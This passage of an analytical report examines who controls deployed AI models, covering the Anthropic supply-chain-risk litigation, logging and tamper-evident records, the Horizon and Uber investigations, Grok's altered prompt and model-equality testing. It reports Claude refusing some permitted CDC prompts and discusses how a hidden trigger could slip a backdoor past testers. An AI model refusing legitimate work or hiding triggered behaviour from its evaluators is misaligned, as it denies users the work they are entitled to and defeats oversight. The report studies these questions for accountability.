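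But if 300 did, it would be an open question whether a change in 3% of cases makes a new model. The answer might depend on whether the 300 were random or all belonged to single mothers. The report says such thresholds are hard to set, and recommends experiments to test how well computation and other proxies predict changes in behaviour. The Commission's threshold is a bad way to decide who caused a particular harm, but until there are such results, it is defensible for deciding who has to file documents.

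### Dividing the blame

Even a perfect measure of how much the model changed would not show how much of the harm each party caused. Wang and colleagues argue that once someone has fine-tuned a model or built it into a larger application, the result "cannot be cleanly disaggregated" into its original parts. The parts may still interact even if investigators can switch each one on and off separately.

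Suppose the investigators rerun a month of claims through different versions of the fraud tool. With the old model and the old prompt, they find 100 wrongful suspensions. Changing only the model raises the number to 110, and changing only the prompt raises it to 120. Changing both raises it to 300.

If the investigators add the new model first, it accounts for 10 of the 200 extra suspensions and the prompt accounts for the other 190. If they add the prompt first, it accounts for 20 and the model for 180. They could average the two results, which gives 95 for the model and 105 for the prompt. That may be a fair way to split a bill, but the parties would have to accept it as a convention. Neither the experiment alone nor a register of layers would show which order is right.

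Hilbert concedes that each company's share is difficult to prove when one supplies data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. Where the contributions can't be separated, Hilbert would make the contributors jointly liable, so that the injured person doesn't have to work out who contributed what. Making them all liable to pay is a sensible way to protect claimants, but it doesn't establish who was in control.

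That difference is the main weakness of the broadest view, because a party can shape a model without keeping any power over the system that uses it. The developer's past choices may have contributed to a wrongful suspension, but the developer may be unable to change the vendor's prompt or fine-tuned copy. Teichmann makes a similar point about the AI Act's lighter duties for some open models. Once a developer releases the weights, it gives up direct control over what others do with them, and more of the responsibility passes to whoever puts the model to use.

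## Whether a developer still controls a model it has handed over

A developer can give a copy of its model's weights to a single customer instead of publishing them. The customer runs the model on closed machines, and the developer keeps supplying newer models. In 2026, US courts had to consider what power the developer retains under this arrangement, after the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

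In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department. The courts reviewed separate orders under different laws, so one order can be unlawful and the other lawful.

### From Anthropic to the military

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the facts. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's part in deployment ended once it supplied a model to the department or to a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the department then tested the model, and contractors built Claude into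 some of the products they sold to the government.

For a long time, nobody in the department treated Anthropic as a danger. The department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million over two years.

Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to behave well, runs safeguards that watch for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes customers accept a usage policy. The monitoring safeguards are much weaker in Claude Gov. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

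The usage policy was also looser, allowing the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. It always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits and could not see whether the department followed them.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform, and the department demanded its "any lawful use" language. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave partly technical reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and he thought that if it were used for surveillance, it might collect more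 about Americans than its user intended. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

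### The department's claims and the court record

The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2. Anthropic answered it in court with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy.

| What Michael claimed | What the court record contained |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation | Anthropic cannot access or shut down a model once the department has deployed it |
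| Anthropic could alter the model's behaviour during an operation | A deployed model is static, and changing it means training a new model to replace it |
| Claude could "drift" and degrade as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed model cannot degrade or change on its own |
| The model could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The department and cloud providers test each new model before the department approves it |
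| Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions | Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two limits |

A deployed model's weights are fixed numbers in a file, so the model doesn't change. Makers of ordinary software often send small corrections, but the department can get a different Claude only by replacing the model. Before it does, testers give the new model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with what people would answer. Anthropic responds to the testers' feedback, but it does not run or supervise the tests and cannot see the department's prompts.

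Almost all of this evidence came from Anthropic's own employees, and an auditor would normally want to check it independently. But the department had the motive and the means to contradict it. The people who ran the department's systems were best placed to find any hidden way in that Anthropic had. They had checked for malicious intrusions when they audited the Anthropic technology already in use, and the government never claimed that they found any.

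The dispute over an "approval role" is harder to settle. Michael later said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin treated this as an offer to make the limits more flexible, while Michael saw a private company inserting itself into military decisions. Both descriptions are fair. An officer who honoured the contract might have had to wait for Anthropic to answer, but nothing technical would have stopped an officer from ignoring it, and Anthropic might never have found out.

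Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had raised a concern with one of the department's software vendors about Claude's use in a military operation. The record doesn't show whether the concern was about reliability, law or morality, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection. The incident is weak evidence of control, but it shows that a developer with no access to prompts can hear about its model's use from other companies in the supply chain.

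The government then changed its argument. On March 17, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the time both sides asked for a final ruling, the government's lawyers said real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They feared instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and political views into a new model before delivering it.

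### The August ruling for Anthropic

On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The designation before her rested on a law that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Under that law, a company is a supply chain risk if "an adversary" might use its products to sabotage such a system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. Lin held that this refers to covert acts, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not acting covertly. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, read the law the same way. Congress passed the law in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to put malware on the department's classified networks.

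Lin answered the argument about future versions by saying that the department decides when to deploy a new model and tests it first, so it faced no emergency that could excuse it from hearing Anthropic's side before acting. Lin also said the risk was not specific to Anthropic, because many defense suppliers could try to hide an unwanted function in an update. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

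That left only the department's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin found came mainly from the company's public criticism. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process.

The government's conduct made its fears harder to believe. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials also kept discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. The department had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

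The department remained free to stop buying Claude. The ruling is strong evidence that Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model, because nobody disputed this. Lin found that the department had not shown urgency or any concrete reason to expect sabotage. She did not find that a developer has no influence over later versions.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief for the department in the appeals case. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a better argument than the claim about remote shutdown, because military planners have to take contract terms seriously even when nobody can enforce them technically, and they may avoid a tool whose supplier could accuse them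 of a breach. But it supports choosing another supplier, which the department could do without calling Anthropic a potential saboteur.

### The September ruling for the department

Hegseth had also excluded Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that this was a separate designation under separate authority. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, while the law in the San Francisco case refers more narrowly to "an adversary".

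Anthropic challenged this designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of having a court manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

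At the May 19 hearing, two of the three judges focused more on how unpredictable a model is than on whether Anthropic could access it. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," said Judge Gregory Katsas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

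The judges divided the same way on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Rao, and Henderson dissented. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that the "continued integration of Claude" into its systems, by the department or its contractors, was a national security risk covered by the Act (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). According to the Clearinghouse, the majority reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job.

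The Clearinghouse also reports that Henderson thought Anthropic fit the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. That would be a strange reason to dissent from a ruling for the department, so the summary is probably missing the word "not".

The majority's phrase "continued integration" fits the department's later argument better than its original one. A department that continues to integrate Claude will keep receiving new models shaped by Anthropic's training choices, so a risk could remain even if nobody at Anthropic can access or change the copy now running.

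But the judges' concern about unpredictability is separate from the question of control. If a model is a black box, its developer can't fully predict it either. Opacity also makes it hard to prove that a developer has hidden nothing in a model, whoever the developer is. To exclude Anthropic, the department also needed a reason to distrust Anthropic, and the majority left that judgment largely to Hegseth. The majority's ruling is therefore better evidence of how far courts will defer to a defense secretary than of who controls Claude.

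The difference between the statutes only partly explains why the courts disagreed. Anthropic raised free speech and due process claims in both cases, and it won on them in San Francisco and lost in Washington.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, a group of former national security officials and several Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

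The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed pro-executive rulings, which is a small basis for a forecast.

### The refusals at the disease control agency

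The government's briefs repeatedly cited a 2025 incident as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with partner companies and the government to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. The district court found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

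This example supports the view that a developer who shapes a model shares control of it. Choices Anthropic made before the CDC used the model delayed some of the agency's work. No Anthropic employee had to watch the conversation or decide to interrupt it. The agency then depended at least partly on Anthropic to fix the problem.

Some of the refusals may have come from commercial Claude's real-time safeguards, so the incident doesn't prove that training caused them. Anthropic can adjust safeguards on a service it still runs, but a refusal that comes from training would go with the model into a closed network, where Anthropic could not remove it without supplying a new version. An auditor could check the cause by running the same prompts through the same model with the safeguards switched off.

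Even if training was the cause, Anthropic had not decided to obstruct the CDC. It had built a model for the general public, and a question about how a disease spreads may deserve more caution when it comes from a stranger than from an epidemiologist. A manufacturer that fits speed limiters to its lorries affects every journey they make without driving them. But if the owner has to go back to the manufacturer to have a limiter adjusted, the manufacturer has kept some power over the lorry. Anthropic had kept similar power over the model the CDC was using.

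The incident provides little evidence about the department's main fear, which was changes that nobody would notice. The CDC's staff could see that Claude was refusing their prompts. They would have had much more trouble noticing if a model had answered every question but answered some slightly worse.

### The running copy and the next version

Most of the disagreement comes from confusing control of the running copy with control over new versions. The department and its contractors controlled the copy of Claude on the department's systems. They chose its tasks, could read what it wrote, and could switch it off. Control over new versions was divided. Anthropic decided how to train the next model and the department decided whether to install it, so neither could put a new version into service alone.

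The department's best argument is that it can't realistically refuse new versions for long. Models improve so quickly that a military still using its 2025 copy would soon have a much weaker tool than its rivals. The department therefore has to keep accepting new models from the same company, and it can't read the weights to find out what the company has changed. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

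Testers can easily miss a rare fault that users will later encounter. Suppose a new model has a dangerous fault that appears at random in one prompt out of 100,000. If the department's testers try 10,000 prompts, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault even once. They would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance. If military staff then send the model a million prompts a month, they will encounter the fault about ten times in the first month. A saboteur could make bad behaviour even harder to find by tying it to a rare phrase or situation that the testers were unlikely to try.

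A developer could also use its control over versions openly. Suppose Anthropic announced that it had trained its next model to refuse any work on autonomous weapons. The department's tests would confirm the change, but the department would still have to accept the new model, keep an ageing one or find another supplier. This would give Anthropic bargaining power without any sabotage.

Anthropic's best argument is that influencing a product before delivery does not give a developer control over what the customer does with it afterwards. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, so it couldn't wait for someone to cross one of its limits and then intervene. To interfere, it would have had to guess the circumstances months ahead, build the right reaction into the model, and get it past testers who were trying out the department's intended uses. If it had been caught, it would probably have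 lost its government business. If the mere ability to do this counts as control, every company that supplies the military with software updates also has control.

The department was also less dependent on Anthropic than its argument suggests. At the February meeting, Hegseth told the company that he "had many other vendors to choose from". The six-month transition also weakens the government's argument. If officials believed that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation, they were taking a serious risk by keeping it in service for six months after publicly denouncing the company. They may have kept it because they had no quick replacement, but that would mean they needed Claude more than Hegseth had admitted.

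Based on the evidence in the San Francisco case, Anthropic did not control the running copy in any technical sense. It had some control over which version the department used, depending on how easily the department could refuse a new one. A customer can turn down a version it dislikes if it has thorough tests, a second supplier and an old model that still does the job, but with none of these it has to take what the developer sends.

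The benefits agency's vendor was much closer to the second position. Its fraud tool ran on a cloud platform, so the vendor had to change models when the developer retired the old one. If the vendor had held its own copy, as the department did, it could have kept the old model running while it compared the two on January's claims. It could then have decided whether and when to use the new model on claimants' cases, although the developer would still have decided what that model was like.

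## What access logs can prove about who acted

To find out what an organization did to a system, not just what it could have done, investigators usually need *access logs*, which record what each account did and when. Often the organization under investigation holds these logs, and the people who most want to see them have no right to. Anthropic, for example, can't read the risk scores that Claude Gov records.

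### Five kinds of record

In the benefits case, each organization would hold part of the evidence.

| Record | What it shows | Usual holder in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in log | Which account signed in, when, and from which internet address | Each organization, for its own accounts |
| Administrator log | Changes to settings, permissions and storage | Cloud company, with the vendor able to read most of it |
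| Version and system-prompt history | Every earlier text of the prompt or settings, and the account that saved it | Vendor |
| Prompt and output log | What the tool received and what it wrote | Vendor; the agency has only the scores and reasons |
| Trace of tool calls | Each search, letter or other action an AI agent took, in order | Vendor, with a matching record in the system the agent used |

An *agent* is a model that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. Suppose the vendor turned the fraud tool into an agent that could search the wage database itself. Its trace might show that it searched for a claimant's name, found two people and picked the wrong one. The agency's database would log the search under the vendor's account, so the agency couldn't tell from its own log whether a person or the model ran it.

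*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss many serious failures, because these come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. For example, the log of the March suspensions would show that a caseworker's account approved each one, but not whether the caseworker had read the tool's reasons. An auditor could learn more from the approval times. Someone who approved 40 suspensions in two minutes spent an average of three seconds on each and can't have read all 40 explanations.

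### Five entries from three organizations

Suppose that on the morning of March 11, caseworkers find people with scores in the 70s on their list for suspension, though the threshold is supposed to be 80. Investigators collect these entries from the evening before:

| Time, March 10 | Held by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 21:02:10 | Vendor | Account m.reyes signs in from address 203.0.113.24 |
| 21:04:31 | Cloud company | Account m.reyes opens administrator session 7F3A from 203.0.113.24 |
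| 21:06:48 | Cloud company | Session 7F3A saves version 42 of the settings file |
| 21:06:50 | Vendor | Version 42 replaces version 41; the threshold changes from 80 to 70 |
| 21:09:15 | Agency | A claim with a score of 74 goes on the list for suspension |

The account name and internet address link the vendor's sign-in to the cloud session, the session number links that session to the settings file, and the version number links the file to the new threshold. The agency's entry shows that the change affected real claims. With only their own records, the agency could see that claims were affected but not why, and the cloud company could see that a file had changed but not how this affected claimants.

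Together, the entries are strong evidence that someone using the account m.reyes lowered the threshold. They don't show whether that person had permission, so investigators would need another record, such as an approved change request. If there isn't one, the change may have been unauthorized, or a manager may have agreed to it by phone.

### How the chain breaks

Suppose that four engineers knew the password to an account called support-admin. The log entries would still be consistent with each other, but any of the four could have made them. Investigators would need evidence from outside the logs, perhaps the shift rota or a record of whose phone received the sign-in code. Giving each engineer a separate account would have avoided most of this uncertainty, although a thief could still use someone else's password.

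Clock errors can be just as damaging. If the agency's clock was five minutes slow, its entry would read 21:04:15, and the claim scoring 74 would seem to have reached the list more than two minutes before anyone changed the threshold. The vendor could then argue that something else was to blame. Investigators can correct for this by comparing events that both organizations recorded. If the agency logged sending a claim at 20:30:00 and the vendor logged receiving it at 20:35:00, and other claims show the same gap, the clocks probably disagree by about five minutes.

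Missing entries are harder to repair. Suppose the cloud company keeps administrator logs for 90 days and the agency starts investigating in July, when both of the company's entries are already gone. The vendor's log still shows m.reyes signing in shortly before the change, but if three colleagues were also signed in that evening, any of them could have made it. The reason the entries are missing also matters. If session 7F3A had permission to delete logs, the main suspect could have removed the evidence, and investigators might not notice unless the entries were numbered or someone else had a copy.

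### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the logs must help identify situations in which the system could become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor its operation. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives this duty the same starting dates as the other high-risk duties, so it applies to a system like the fraud tool from December 2, 2027.

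The Act leaves most of the detail to the provider. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Some compliance guides, such as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, present a similar list as though it covered every high-risk system.

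For the fraud tool, the vendor would have to work out which events to log. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each use of the model, along with the versions of the data and the training runs behind it, so that engineers can trace a bad result back to the data that produced it. Threshold changes surely belong in the log too, since they can alter whose payments the tool stops, but Article 12 doesn't specifically mention settings or the people who change them.

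Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs, and Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. That exception matters because prompt logs for a benefits tool contain many personal details about claimants, which the agency and vendor shouldn't keep longer than they need.

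Six months is short for this kind of dispute. Log entries from March 10 could lawfully be deleted on September 10, and a claimant who appealed in October would then be too late to obtain them. If appeals routinely take a year, the vendor could hardly argue that six months suits the purpose of a benefits tool, but the Act initially leaves that judgment to the vendor and agency.

Both articles also apply only to logs the organization controls. The agency must keep its record of scores and approvals, and the vendor must keep its prompts and version history. Neither has to keep the cloud company's record of its engineers' actions, because neither holds that record.

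### Tamper-evident logs

An organization that keeps its own logs can usually edit them. A *tamper-evident* log doesn't prevent this, but it makes later edits detectable. It uses a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short number, so that changing even one character of the text almost certainly changes the number. Each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

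Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two together, and H is the hash function.

A toy version of this starts with a hash of 17. To get each entry's hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the threshold in the entry, and keep the last two digits. The log below records a threshold of 80, then the engineer's change to 70, then a change back to 80. The last column shows the log after someone altered the second entry to hide the engineer's change.

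| Entry | Original threshold | Original hash | Hash after altering entry 2 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 70 | 63 | 73 |
| 3 | 80 | 21 | 91 |

The third entry is unchanged, but its hash goes from 21 to 91. Anyone who wrote down 21 beforehand can tell that someone altered the log. The toy function is easy to cheat, because a threshold of 170 would give the same hash as 70. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a number 256 binary digits long, and there is no publicly known practical way to find another entry with the same hash.

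The vendor could still alter the entry and recalculate every later hash, leaving a log that looks consistent. To prevent this, it has to regularly give the latest hash to someone it can't influence. If it sent one to the agency every midnight, it couldn't secretly rewrite anything from earlier days, but an engineer who lowered the threshold at 21:06 would still have almost three hours to cover it up.

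Hashing can't reveal an event that nobody logged, or show whether an entry was true when it was written. If a colleague used m.reyes's account and the log records that m.reyes acted, the hash chain shows only that nobody has altered the entry since.

### Hardware attestation

*Hardware attestation* lets a computer prove what software it has loaded. As the machine starts, a protected chip or part of the processor calculates hashes of the software. To check the machine, an outsider sends it a new random number each time. The hardware signs the hashes and the random number together, using a secret key that never leaves it. The outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the expected software. An old answer would fail the check because it would contain a different random number.

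The agency could use attestation to check that the vendor's server had started with the approved software, but attestation covers only what the hardware measures. If the fraud tool read its threshold from a separate settings file after starting, the attestation would be identical whether the threshold was 80 or 70. The agency also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone may exploit a flaw in the approved software without changing its hash.

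Combining the two methods strengthens the evidence, because attested software can write a hash-chained log that the vendor's administrators would find hard to falsify. The log still would not prove who was using an account, whether that person had permission, or whether a manager had told them to act.

### The Post Office and Fujitsu

Before these questions arose for AI, the English courts had to decide who could have changed the accounts of local post offices. In 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu operated. Contractors called *subpostmasters* ran most branches. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters.

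The subpostmasters who sued the Post Office argued that Horizon itself was at fault. One issue was whether Fujitsu could alter a branch's accounts remotely. Richard Roll, who had worked at Fujitsu, gave evidence that he had inserted transactions without subpostmasters knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses at first said this was impossible, and the Post Office's computer expert claimed to have "established" that subpostmasters would have seen any such entries. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu's witnesses admitted that Roll was right.

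*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. A Fujitsu witness confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it. An investigator who trusted the branch's records could therefore have blamed the wrong person. The fraud tool would have the same flaw if the vendor's support staff could approve a suspension under a caseworker's name.

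Fujitsu's other records could not make up for this. It had no logs of what its most powerful users did before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs showed only when those users signed on and off, and both sides' experts agreed that even the later logs were of little use as evidence of remote access. The experts established that staff used one powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day, but there was little evidence of what they used it for. According to the experts, anyone with this role could do more or less whatever they wanted. Fujitsu's whole third-line support team had it for years, although internal documents recorded that they weren't supposed to have it.

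The Post Office had meanwhile used the lack of evidence in its own defence. In a draft that the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has released, the Post Office's lawyers argued that no subpostmaster had been able to identify a particular transaction that the Post Office had altered without consent. This was a poor argument, because subpostmasters could see their own transaction records for only 42 days, later 60, and an entry that Fujitsu had inserted could look like one of theirs.

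The Post Office had trouble getting the facts too. Only the audit data recorded which keys someone had pressed in a branch, and the Post Office had to request that data from Fujitsu, which had a system of charges for such requests. The Post Office also depended on Fujitsu to work out whether a fault in Horizon had caused a shortfall. Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to keep its powers from the court and might not have fully disclosed them even to the Post Office. As a result, the Post Office had misled the public.

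The judgment shows that Fujitsu, whose staff had the power to change the accounts, was also responsible for recording how they used it. Subpostmasters had no independent record to set against Fujitsu's denials until a former employee came forward. The judgment doesn't establish that remote access caused any particular shortfall, and much of it is about software faults.

### Uber's test car

US investigators had much better evidence after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The car was a Volvo with Uber's driving system added. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, had to find out why neither company's technology had stopped the car.

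Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that both companies thought the two systems were incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Volvo had therefore made it possible for Uber to design the car so that Volvo's braking switched off.

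The logs were consistent with this explanation. Volvo's module for its driver-assistance systems had recorded no activity from them during the trip, and Uber's data showed that Uber's system was driving. Without Uber's data, the empty log could have meant only that a recorder had failed. Most of what Volvo's other modules had recorded, such as the car's speed around the time of impact, also appeared in Uber's data, and the investigators found the two sets consistent. To deceive the NTSB about those details, Uber would have had to match records in equipment that another company had built.

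Uber's data also showed that its system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system recognized an emergency but delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. By then it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and its design allowed only a gradual slowdown and a warning sound, which came 0.2 seconds before impact.

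The person in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information from Uber's system. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Records the police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. An account can play a programme that nobody is watching, but a camera inside the car showed her looking down towards where she had put her phone. As with the five entries in the benefits case, the account record was much more convincing alongside evidence about the person.

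The logs didn't establish who was to blame. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. It learned about those practices from interviews and company documents. For example, it found that Uber rarely checked footage from cameras that could have caught drivers using their phones. The word "operator" was also ambiguous. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, lists Uber as the operator, while the final report uses the word for the woman in the driver's seat.

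### Grok's changed prompt

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about something else. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised new checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review.

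This account is plausible, because a single instruction in a system prompt could produce such replies and xAI had little reason to invent a failure in its own review process. But the public couldn't see the sign-in records, the change history or any approvals. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. If an executive had ordered the change over the phone, the log entry might look the same, and the company would have a strong reason to call the change unauthorized.

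Even the time of the change is uncertain, because xAI gave it in "PST", Pacific Standard Time, but California is on daylight time in May. The change happened at 11:15 universal time if xAI meant standard time, or 10:15 if it meant daylight time. To match the change with another company's logs, an investigator would need to know which.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). The repetition makes the explanation less reassuring, because if both accounts are true, someone could still change the prompt without approval three months after the company had learned of the problem.

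xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and its history. This lets outsiders compare versions. In July 2025, users complained that Grok's answers had moved to the right, and Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to a change xAI had made to the prompt that week (Fortune (2025)). Publication is a real improvement, but readers still have to trust that the published text matches the one in use. It also doesn't show who inside xAI asked for a change.

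### Who may demand the logs

The Uber investigation went better than the others largely because the NTSB could issue subpoenas and had evidence from Uber, Volvo, the police and the streaming companies, so it didn't have to rely on one company's goodwill. It also made Uber and Volvo parties to the investigation, which gave it access to the engineers who could interpret their own data. The agency still does this. In 2026 it named Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, as a party to its investigation of a collision with a student in Santa Monica.

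No comparable body investigates when an AI system wrongly stops someone's benefits. In the EU, Article 21 of the AI Act will let authorities that give reasons for their request obtain a high-risk system's automatic logs from its provider, but only the logs the provider controls. A claimant will be able to ask the agency to explain the tool's role in a decision, but the Act will give claimants no general right to inspect the logs. A court can order a company to disclose its records, but it can't recover entries that expired before anyone sued.

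The agency would therefore do best to secure the evidence before anything goes wrong. It could require the vendor to send it a record of every change to the prompt, threshold or model version as it happens, including the account name and the approval. Then a vendor engineer could not erase the only record of a change, and the agency would know by 21:07 on March 10 that the threshold had fallen.

The vendor might object that its logs contain trade secrets or other customers' data. That is a good reason to leave out some material or have an independent third party hold it, but it doesn't justify keeping the agency from learning that someone has changed the threshold for its claimants.

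## How outsiders find out whose model is running

People who can't get a system's logs can often still send it prompts and study the answers, which may be enough to identify the model that is running. The product's name often doesn't identify it, because a company can build on someone else's model and sell the result under its own brand, and a host can advertise one model and run another.

A host can save money by running a smaller model than the customer ordered, or a *quantized* copy, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits to use less memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a host may also redirect requests to another model when the one a customer ordered is overloaded. In each case, the customer pays the same price and sees the same name. If the fraud tool's vendor rented its model from such a host, even the vendor might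 not know why the scores had shifted.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A model usually gives varying answers to the same prompt, so one odd answer doesn't prove that a service is running a different model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares a set of answers from a commercial service with a set from a reference copy of the model. It tests whether answers from different sets resemble each other less than answers from the same set.

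They measure resemblance by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If k̄ is the average number of matches, their statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), is:

MMD = k̄(reference, reference) + k̄(service, service) − 2 × k̄(reference, service)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them should be close to zero. Suppose the reference copy answers a prompt with "claim looks valid" and "claim looks false", and the service answers "claim seems valid" and "claim seems false". The two reference answers match in two word positions, and so do the two service answers. Answers from different sets match in 1.5 positions on average, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

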